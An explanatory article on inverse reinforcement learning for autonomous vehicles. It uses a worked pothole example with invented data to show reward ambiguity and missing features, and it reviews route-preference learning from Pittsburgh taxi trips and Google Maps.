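# Learning driving objectives from demonstrations: potholes and other hazards in autonomous vehicle navigation

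## Why a car's objective is inferred from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In autonomous driving, it is used to give a car an objective, which specifies what the car should achieve and avoid, and how much of one aim it should give up for another. Going round a pothole usually means a small delay and a small shift in lane position, but either can be large, and the car needs some basis for choosing when the detour is worth it. Human drivers make this choice many times a day without putting it into words, so researchers record their driving and try to infer the objective behind it.

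Suppose a driver comes up to a pothole, moves half a metre to the left, passes it and moves back. The driver may have wanted to protect the tyre, to keep the ride smooth for a sleeping passenger, or simply to follow the car in front, which had also moved left. All three motives produce the same recording on this stretch of road, but they lead to different driving elsewhere. With no car in front, the driver who was only following would drive straight into the pothole. Broken glass can damage a tyre but hardly shakes the car, so a driver who cares about tyres would avoid it, while one who cares only about comfort would not. A car built around the wrong motive can therefore seem well trained until it meets different road conditions.

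### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the Markov decision process, the formal model that most IRL methods use. A state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the pothole's location, and the other vehicles. An action is something the driver can do next, such as braking or steering left, and the model gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, speeds or road segments over time. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory.

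The reward function puts the objective into mathematical form. It scores each state, and the best policy is the one that collects the highest total over time, with later rewards usually counting a little less. (Engineers often work with costs instead; a cost is a negative reward.) A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature, a measured property of the situation, and each w is the weight that sets how much the feature counts. One feature might be 1 when a wheel strikes the pothole and 0 otherwise; another might count seconds of delay. With a weight of −10 on a strike and −1 on each second, the car should accept a delay of up to ten seconds to avoid one strike. Doubling both weights doesn't change that trade-off, so the best policy stays the same. The formula cannot represent a preference about anything missing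 from the feature list, and in this form of IRL people still write that list.

The weights in a driving objective are hard to set by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms for those and then has to tune every term against the others. The difficulty also arises outside driving. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera pixels.

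People can drive past a pothole even if they can't say how many seconds avoiding a jolt is worth, so demonstrations are a practical way to convey what a car should aim for. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) argue in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that showing a robot a behaviour is often easier than engineering it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. However, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that inconsistent or poor demonstrators may not yield the performance designers want.

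### Copying the steering or inferring the reason

The two main ways to learn from a demonstration are behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Behaviour cloning trains a model to output the action that the human took in each recorded state, without using a reward function. It has been used in driving since the late 1980s, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. Osa and colleagues credit ALVINN with driving autonomously across North America. IRL infers a reward function from the demonstrations, then plans with it.

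A cloned policy for the pothole amounts to something like "when the camera image looks like this, steer left by this much". If a lorry is in the space to the left, the car needs a different manoeuvre, and the recording doesn't contain one. An IRL system would have weights for hitting the hole, for delay and for closeness to other vehicles. Its planner can use them to compare options that no demonstrator took on that road, such as braking behind the lorry or passing the hole on the right. Gammelli and colleagues make the same contrast with routes across a city. Cloning might teach a robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at one the expert never visited, whereas IRL might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs.

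Cloning also suffers from what the textbook calls covariate shift. A small error by the copied policy puts the car slightly off any path a human drove, where the policy's predictions are worse, so the next error is larger. The DAgger algorithm is one remedy. The learned policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state the car reached, those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. This deals with unfamiliar positions on the road, but the policy still, in effect, only matches responses to situations, without representing what the responses were meant to achieve.

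The usefulness of an inferred objective depends on whether it is correct. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a change in how the vehicle responds to its controls, such as on a wet road, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as before. But a wrong reward function transfers just as well. If every recorded swerve happened behind another swerving car, following the car ahead and avoiding the pothole are spuriously correlated, meaning that they occur together in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. An IRL system that assigns the reward to following will plan to follow the next car even if it drives into a pothole.

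### Many rewards fit the same driving

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment (quoted in Ramachandran and Amir, 2007, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

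For a finite set of states the test is short. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the driver acts as observed, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

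(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who goes on driving as observed. So the inequality requires that the driver's own action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

If every state has the same reward c, every state also has the same long-run value, c/(1 − γ). All actions then lead to equally valuable states, and the left-hand side is exactly zero. The condition therefore holds whatever the driver does, so a constant reward fits a driver who aims for the pothole as well as one who avoids it. The best-known case is the reward that is zero everywhere, with all weights at zero.

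Constant rewards are implausible and easy to rule out, but plausible alternatives are harder to exclude. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the expert's behaviour makes sense if the reward is in any one of three states. Also, if two rewards each satisfy the inequality, so does any positive combination of them. A mix of a reward for sparing the tyres and a reward for following therefore fits any behaviour that each fits alone.

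This is reward ambiguity, and it does not stem from a shortage of recordings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats it as a key issue even when the learner knows the entire policy. A thousand more drives behind the same swerving car would not show whether the driver was protecting the tyre or following the car ahead. A drive past the same hole on an empty road could, which is presumably why Russell's statement asks for a variety of circumstances.

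Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since many different sets of numbers lead to the same driving everywhere. A learned reward is misaligned if it differs, in a way that changes behaviour, from the intended objective, which is the one the demonstrators or designers want the car to have. Comparing the numbers is a poor way to detect this. Arora and Doshi note that two rewards can agree almost everywhere, differ for a few states and actions, and produce considerably different behaviour. They prefer to score the learned policy and the expert's policy with the true reward and measure how much worse the learned one does. This requires knowing the true reward, which researchers know in a simulation they built but not for a human driver.

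### How IRL methods choose one reward

Every IRL method needs an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Much of the field uses one of three kinds of assumption.

Maximum margin methods prefer the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. Ng and Russell maximised the gap between the observed action and the next best one, capped the size of the rewards so that the gap couldn't grow without limit, and added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. A constant reward produces no gap, so the method doesn't select it. Abbeel and Ng's method finds reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the expert's lead is close to zero.

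By then the learned policy has nearly the same average feature totals as the expert, with about as many pothole strikes and about as much delay. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy does nearly as well as the expert under it, even if the recovered weights are wrong. This guarantee is narrow for a road-going car because the totals match on the roads of the demonstrations. On a different road, the wrong weights may make the car drive differently from the expert.

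Real drivers cause a second difficulty. Some swerve, some don't, and the same person does both in a week. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that margin methods have significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, a situation that they say arises quite frequently. Their own method treats the choice of path as a matter of probability:

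P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z

Here reward(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely, so better paths are more common, but worse ones still occur. The exponential form has the greatest entropy of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the drivers' average feature totals, meaning that it adds no assumptions beyond those totals.

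Fitting adjusts the weights until the model's feature totals match the drivers'. If the model predicts more pothole strikes than the drivers had, the weight on strikes becomes more negative. An all-zero reward now implies that drivers take every path equally often, which is refuted if they regularly avoid the hole. The model also scores whole paths, so equally good routes get equal probability. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a third of the probability, while a model that assigns probability one turn at a time gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy still can't distinguish the effect of the pothole from that of the leading car if the two features rise and fall together in every available path, because weight on either one matches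 the totals.

Bayesian IRL keeps the rivals in play. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, a probability for each reward function before any driving comes in, and update it on the observed actions:

P(R | actions) ∝ exp(α × Σ Q*(s, a, R)) × P(R)

Q* is the total future reward, according to R, of taking the observed action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. α represents confidence in the driver's skill. The method outputs a probability distribution over rewards, which might put half the probability on sparing the tyre and divide the rest between comfort and following. Where the recordings fit several rewards equally well, their relative probabilities come from the prior. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random artificial problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with imperfect agents as the demonstrators, and it recovered rewards substantially closer to the true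 ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given an optimal and fully known policy, returns the single most probable reward under one particular prior, so in that setting its margin heuristic is equivalent to a prior belief about rewards.

A car still has to choose how to drive when it has a distribution over possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the mean of that distribution. This policy is convenient to compute, but it may have the car drive by a compromise between the tyre, comfort and leader objectives that no demonstrator held.

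### Missed potholes, wrong objectives and bad plans

When a car with a learned reward drives into a pothole, a bystander sees the same event whatever the cause. At least three faults could explain it. The perception system may have missed the hole, perhaps because it was filled with water, in which case the reward's penalty for hitting potholes had no effect. The system may have detected the hole, but the penalty was so small that driving through scored better than avoiding it. Or detection and reward may both have been fine, and the planner failed to find a way around. It is also possible that nothing went wrong, since the intended objective may require hitting the hole when a cyclist is alongside.

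The usual mathematical formulation of planning separates the objective from the search for a path. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, write the task as minimising a cost function over the next several time steps, subject to how the vehicle can move, limits on its controls, and avoiding collisions. This separation helps engineers investigate why a car hit a pothole. If the logs show that the car had detected the hole, they can use the learned reward to score the path it drove and a detour it could safely have driven. If the detour scores higher, the fault is probably in the planner. If the path through the hole scores higher, the planner worked correctly and the reward is suspect.

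Human drivers fail in the same ways, and their failures enter the training data. A driver who hits a pothole after dark may not have seen it. A method that assumes the driver knew about the pothole will treat the hit as evidence that the driver doesn't mind potholes, and will lower the weight it gives to avoiding them. When Russell stated the problem, he asked for measurements of the agent's sensory inputs as well as its behaviour. Those measurements would matter here, because a phone's position log doesn't record what the driver could see.

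Whether such a diagnosis is possible on a finished car depends on how the car was built. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) compares cars that have separate modules for perception, planning and control with cars in which one network maps sensor data to steering and braking. In a modular car, an early mistake can spread, as when a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and a collision, but engineers can trace it back to the module where it began. In an end-to-end car, the source is often hard to identify. The car may have no record of a detected pothole and no strike weight that engineers can read. They would then have to test the car with and without the pothole, the leading car and the lorry on the left, and watch how it responds.

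## Worked example: what drives past one pothole reveal

This example uses invented data, simple enough to check on a pocket calculator. A road has one pothole, and each driver who reaches it either drives over it or shifts one unit to the side and goes round. The reward has two features:

reward = w_p × pothole strikes + w_d × units of sideways shift

Driving over the pothole therefore scores w_p, and going round it scores w_d. In the maximum entropy model, the ratio between the probabilities of two choices depends only on the difference between their rewards:

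P(round) / P(over) = exp(w_d − w_p)

Of 80 recorded passes, 70 go round the pothole and 10 go over it. The ratio is 7, so w_d − w_p = ln 7 ≈ 1.95.

### One equation, two unknown weights

The 80 passes determine only the difference between the weights. The pairs (w_p, w_d) = (−2, −0.05) and (−5, −3.05) fit the passes equally well, because both predict that seven in eight drivers will go around the pothole.

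Suppose each pair of weights controls a car, and both cars come to a wider pothole that takes a two-unit shift to avoid. Going round now scores 2w_d. For the first car, going round scores −0.10 and driving over scores −2, so it goes round with probability 0.87. For the second car, the scores are −6.10 and −5, so it goes round with probability only 0.25.

An algorithm that fits these data still returns a single pair of weights. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of model to recordings from roundabouts. Its update rule changes each weight in proportion to the remaining gap between the model's feature total and the drivers'. Suppose we apply this rule to the pothole data, starting both weights at zero and omitting the paper's penalty on large weights. The model first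 predicts 40 strikes and 40 shifts, while the drivers had 10 and 70. Because every pass contains exactly one strike or one shift, each step lowers w_p and raises w_d by equal amounts, until they reach about −0.97 and +0.97. These weights fit the data perfectly, but the positive w_d rewards the car for moving sideways, so it would do so 73% of the time on an empty road. Starting both weights at −4 leads to about −4.97 and −3.03, which fit just as well.

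The weights also don't capture differences between drivers. The equation is the same whether every driver goes round the pothole seven times in eight or 70 drivers always go round and 10 never do. Wu and colleagues say the reward their method learns is essentially an average over the demonstrations.

### What a clear road adds

Suppose the researchers also record 100 drivers on a stretch with no pothole, and 5 of them drift one unit to the side. Going straight scores zero there and drifting scores w_d, so exp(w_d) = 5/95 and w_d ≈ −2.94. Subtracting 1.95 from w_d gives w_p ≈ −4.89. Each weight now has one value, and the car takes the wide detour with probability 0.27. A planner that always picks the best-scoring path would drive over the wide pothole every time.

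Recordings from a road without a pothole supplied the missing information about potholes, because they showed how much drivers dislike moving sideways when they have no reason to. The estimate is fragile because it depends on only five drivers having drifted. The probability of the wide detour would be 0.13 if two had drifted and 0.44 if ten had. The estimate also assumes that a two-unit shift is exactly twice as bad as a one-unit shift. That is probably wrong if the second unit takes the car over the centre line, and the error would not show up in either set of recordings.

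### Drivers who never saw the pothole

So far the calculation has treated all ten strikes as choices. Suppose that eight of those ten drivers never saw the pothole. Removing their eight records from the 180 leaves 70 drivers who went round and 2 who went over, a ratio of 35. With w_d unchanged, w_p falls to about −6.50 and the probability of the wide detour rises to 0.65, so the detour becomes the preferred manoeuvre.

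Such a small change matters because it makes the wide pothole worth avoiding. The largest shift worth making to avoid one strike is w_p divided by w_d. The correction raised this from about 1.7 units to 2.2, and the wide pothole requires a shift of 2.

In practice, position logs don't show which drivers weren't looking, and inattention is only one of the ways in which demonstrators fall short of their own aims. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, put inattention into the maximum entropy model by giving each feature its own attention level:

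P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here θᵢ is the weight on feature i, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrator attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the data equally well.

The method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. People who care about a feature and attend to it tend to keep it steady. It compares the observed variation with the variation simulated demonstrators produce when they optimise that feature and when they don't. The robot then names the suspect features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it fits the weights, it assumes that attention to those features was high in the new demonstrations and low in the old ones.

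In simulation, a seven-jointed arm learned to carry a coffee cup from ten initial demonstrations and up to five targeted ones. It generally recovered the reward faster than with queries about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm. Naming the neglected feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average, while asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. However, when the researchers applied the same attention assumptions to the demonstrations from every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what people were attending to during the demonstration. On the road, the equivalent would be to tell drivers about the pothole and record them passing it again.

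### A learner with no pothole feature

A learner can also fail because it lacks the relevant feature. If its only feature is sideways shift, it cannot distinguish the two roads, so it pools their data, which has 75 shifts in 180 passes. The fitted w_d is about −0.34, and the car shifts 42% of the time on both roads, whereas only 5% of the drivers shifted on clear road and 88% did at the pothole.

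| Learner | w_p | w_d | Largest shift worth making to avoid a strike | Chance of going round the wide pothole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole passes only, first pair | −2 | −0.05 | 40 units | 0.87 |
| Pothole passes only, second pair | −5 | −3.05 | 1.6 units | 0.25 |
| With the clear road added | −4.89 | −2.94 | 1.7 units | 0.27 |
| With eight inattentive drivers left out | −6.50 | −2.94 | 2.2 units | 0.65 |
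| Both roads, no pothole feature | none | −0.34 | none | 0.34 |

None of these learners takes oncoming traffic into account, so each is as likely to make a two-unit shift when the next lane has a lorry in it as when it is empty. Real feature lists also have gaps. The list Wu and colleagues used for roundabouts covers speed, acceleration, jerk and two measures of distance to another vehicle, but not the road surface.

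Robots have shown the same fault with real people. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robot arms that learn when someone pushes them during a task. In the paper's example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The arm has no feature for distance to people, but the push also changes its height above the table, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

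Their remedy compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If a much gentler push would have been enough, the person probably meant something else, and the arm changes its weights little or not at all. In a study with 12 people, this brought the arm significantly closer to the desired path when the corrections concerned a feature it lacked. It made no significant difference when the arm had the feature. The method only keeps the arm from learning the wrong lesson, so the arm still doesn't discover what the person wanted.

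Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They fix the overall size of the weights and estimate a separate number, β, that measures how well the best available weights explain what the person did. A β near zero means the behaviour looks random under every objective the robot can represent.

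With a single feature, β is the size of w_d. It is 2.94 for a learner trained only on the clear road, and it drops to 0.34 when the pothole passes are mixed in. An engineer could take that drop as a sign that something is missing, although careless drivers would lower β too. But a learner trained only on the pothole passes gets w_d = +1.95, infers with fair confidence that drivers like moving sideways, and drifts 88% of the time on clear road.

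The arm experiments produced both outcomes. Twelve people guided an arm holding a coffee cup. The arm's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was correctly low for every objective. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the arm inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Confidence fell once the arm had all 12 demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop.

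### Which demonstrations to request

If each recording costs money, the original pothole is a poor place to record more drives, because raising both weights by the same amount changes none of the predictions there.

The wide pothole is better than clear road for estimating w_d. If a driver takes one of two options with probability p, the choice gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about its log-odds, which is largest when the choice is nearly even. On clear road p is 0.05, which gives about 0.05. At the wide pothole p is 0.27, which gives about 0.20. If the difference of 1.95 is already known, about 24 passes at the wide pothole would estimate w_d as precisely as 100 passes on clear road. However, working this out requires a rough estimate of the weights first.

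Researchers call this kind of planning active IRL. According to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lopes and colleagues introduced active learning into IRL by asking what the expert would do in the states where beliefs about the reward leave the expert's action most uncertain. A later, risk-aware approach queries the expert in states where the learner's action might be much worse than the expert's. The 2025 paper instead proposes choosing states that add information about the reward and requesting whole trajectories from them. The difference matters for inconsistent drivers, whose next action can be hard to predict even when their reward is well known.

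A car also has to drive to a state rather than being placed in it, and its designers may not know exactly how the environment will respond. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) addresses this with an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible rewards and explores the regions of an unknown environment that would narrow the range most.

The closest match to the choice between roads is *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026), in which the learner chooses the environment for each of the expert's demonstrations. The expert's reward is always the same, but the environments differ in how they respond to actions or where they start. The method first takes the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that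 would add the most information where little has accumulated. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first stage, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, part of the loss may never go away if good behaviour there depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal.

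Villin and colleagues tested the method on random artificial problems with 20 states and 5 actions, in sets of ten environments. If all ten revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them gave no advantage. The benefit was greatest when the environments differed from one another by unequal amounts. After 100 demonstrations from such sets, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 when the learner chose actively from the start and 0.136 with the warm-up. It was 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn throughout, and 0.244 for IRL from a single environment. When the environments were all about equally different, active choice beat taking turns by only 0.029 to 0.032.

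In a second test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. Like the clear road in the pothole example, these mazes show how the expert behaves without the influence of the main attraction or hazard.

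These environments are tiny compared with a city. The method starts from a known list of features, so it would not discover that a learner needs a pothole feature. But the paper mentions driving simulators as a natural setting for the method, because road conditions are easy to change there and a skilled driver's time is expensive.

People often find it easier to compare two paths than to demonstrate one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use their earlier test for neglected features to decide what to ask. The robot starts by keeping what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discarding what it learned about neglected ones, and assuming that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows people the pairs of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations with robot arms, the learned reward after five questions scored 13.0%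 better than with a standard method, and the largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and a sentence naming the feature being asked about significantly improved the result.

The sentence could also hurt performance in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with the explanations rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. Drivers asked to think only about the pothole would presumably all prefer to miss it, which wouldn't help a car decide how far to move.

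### Choosing a reward when no more data are coming

Sometimes the 80 passes are the only data available, and the car still needs a rule for the wide pothole. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods for choosing one into three groups. Best-case methods take any reward that fits the demonstrations and treat it as the right one, as the update rule did when its starting point determined the answer. Worst-case methods minimise the largest loss possible under any reward that fits. Average-case methods, which include Bayesian IRL, minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the rewards that fit.

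Lazzati and Metelli (2025) developed the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They measure how much performance is lost because the data leave several rewards possible, and they give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, with guarantees for judging which of two policies is preferable.

The wide pothole poses a choice of that kind. Suppose the only candidates are (−2, −0.05) and (−5, −3.05). Going round loses 1.10 units of reward if the second pair is true, and driving over loses 1.90 if the first is true. The worst-case rule and an equal-weight average therefore both favour going round. If a third pair that fits just as well, (−10, −8.05), is added, going round could lose 6.10, and both rules switch to driving over. The answer depends on how extreme a reward the designer is willing to consider. Lazzati and Metelli make the same criticism of worst-case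 methods, which need some limit on the rewards even though it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

They prove that giving every reward within the limits equal weight can still favour some policies over others. In the pothole example, suppose each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 0. Going round the wide pothole is better only if a strike is more than twice as bad as a unit of shift, which is true for a quarter of the possible pairs of weights. Before anyone has driven past, this prior therefore favours driving over the pothole by three to one.

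Their own proposal reshapes the set of rewards so that every policy the expert might have shown gets equal weight, then averages the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Under the maximum entropy model, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. At the original pothole, going round would score ln(7/8) ≈ −0.13 and driving over would score ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08, again a difference of 1.95.

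Lazzati and Metelli tried the idea on a 10 × 10 grid, reversing the arrow controls after the demonstrations. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the places where the expert had taken them. In a state that the expert never visited, their estimators give every action the same reward, so this cautious way of extending someone's behaviour offers little guidance at a pothole of a new width.

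## Route preferences learned from taxi trips and Google Maps users

A driver who knows that a street is full of potholes can take another street. Route choice therefore reflects some of the same trade-offs as swerving, and navigation devices have recorded many millions of routes. Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to learn route preferences, using taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Google later applied a descendant of the method to its worldwide road map.

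### How trips become road costs

In these studies, each road segment is a state, and each turn from one segment to the next is an action. A segment's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and a route's cost is the total over its segments. The destination has zero cost and ends the trip. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights are the same for every destination, so they can learn one set of weights from trips to many places.

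Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that training raises the penalty on features that the model overuses and lowers it on those the model underuses, just as in the pothole example. A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm makes two sweeps across the map to work out how often the model uses each road.

In an invented town, drivers at the first junction can take Mill Street to the station (cost 2) or Park Road to a second junction (cost 1). From there, they can reach the station by Canal Street (cost 1) or Bridge Street (cost 2).

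The backward sweep starts at the station, which has a score of 1. To get a junction's score, multiply exp(−cost) for each road leaving it by the score at the road's far end, then add the results. The second junction scores e⁻¹ + e⁻² ≈ 0.503, and the first scores e⁻² + e⁻¹ × 0.503 ≈ 0.320. The model assigns each road a probability equal to its share of its junction's score. Park Road contributes 0.185 of the 0.320, so its probability is 0.58.

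The forward sweep sends trips from the start according to these probabilities. Of 100 trips, 42 use Mill Street and 58 use Park Road, and those 58 split into 42 on Canal Street and 16 on Bridge Street. If 60 of 100 real drivers took Mill Street, the algorithm then changes each cost in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual number of trips, here by 0.01 per trip, and repeats both sweeps.

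| Road | Cost | Model's trips | Drivers' trips | New cost | Model's trips with new costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | 2.00 | 42 | 60 | 1.82 | 54 |
| Park Road | 1.00 | 58 | 40 | 1.18 | 46 |
| Canal Street | 1.00 | 42 | 30 | 1.12 | 33 |
| Bridge Street | 2.00 | 16 | 10 | 2.06 | 13 |

After enough rounds, the counts match, but the penalties for Mill Street and Park Road are still ambiguous in the same way as the two pothole weights.

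Segments normally share features, so the algorithm compares feature totals rather than individual roads. It moves the reward weights in the direction

drivers' average feature total − Σₛ D(s) φ(s)

where D(s) is the number of times the model expects to visit segment s on a trip, and φ(s) is that segment's list of features. Sharing lets the model put a cost on roads that no recorded driver used. It also spreads mistakes. If drivers avoid Canal Street because of its potholes, but the map only records that it has one lane, the algorithm will raise the cost of one-lane roads all over town.

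### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the readings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split the recordings into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

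The model represented a route by 22 totals: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. None concerned the road surface, although the paper lists maintenance costs among the things drivers probably trade off.

Given the start and end of a test trip, the model predicted a route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, and 53.0% of its predictions matched at least 90% of the distance. A maximum margin method reached 75.3% and 46.6%. The best version of a model that assigns probability one turn at a time, as Bayesian IRL does, reached 77.7% and 50.8%. Predicting the fastest route, with speeds estimated from road type, gave 72.4% and 43.1%. The learned preferences therefore improved the prediction significantly, but travel time alone accounted for most of the overlap.

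The companion paper added time of day, day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures. It also gave every road segment its own feature to account for influences that the map doesn't record. The match rose to 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of trips. That model also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra features alone. The effect of the time and traffic information is easier to isolate in predictions of the driver's next turn, where adding it raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

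The researchers learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers, even though their survey suggests that people's preferences differ a lot. They showed 21 students seven routes between two familiar places and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 changed route depending on the situation.

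### Google's worldwide road map

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used a road graph of 200 million states. They drew 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips from two weeks of journeys by people using the app's active navigation mode. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments.

Ordinary maximum entropy IRL is slow on such a map because the backward sweep has to spread outwards from each destination repeatedly at every training update. It can also fail if road costs get too close to zero. As routes get longer, their number then grows faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sums over routes don't converge. Maximum margin planning avoids both problems because it needs only the best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly, but it performs poorly with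 the noise in real driving.

Barnes and colleagues developed a method called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which treats the near and far parts of a route differently. For the next H steps from each point on a recorded trip, it assigns a probability to every option, as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does. Beyond that horizon, it assumes the driver takes the best route. The method is equivalent to maximum margin planning when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest, but they didn't test this.

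Training still took 1.4 GPU-years, spread over many machines. The researchers divided the world into regions, each with its own model, and merged road segments that had only one exit.

They also compared three forms of reward. The simplest was a weighted sum of features with 3,900 parameters worldwide. The second was a neural network with 144,000 parameters. The third had a separate adjustable number for each of the 360 million links in the road graph, with a penalty for values other than zero. The table shows how often each planner's best route exactly matched a car driver's route in nine test cities.

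| Planner | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2% |
| Receding horizon, weighted features | 45.5% |
| Receding horizon, neural network | 46.3% |
| Receding horizon, one number per link | 49.3% |
| Receding horizon, neural network and one number per link | 50.3% |

The new algorithm's main benefit was speed, and it added little accuracy by itself. With the largest reward model, it beat the next-best IRL method by 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The paper calls both differences significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the accuracy came from the separate number for each link, which suggests that the map's general features omit much of what drivers respond to.

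Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% with the hand-set penalties to 49.6%, which is the reported 15.9% relative improvement. The relative improvement for two-wheelers was 24.1%, although the researchers had no worldwide data for them. Average overlap with the real car routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

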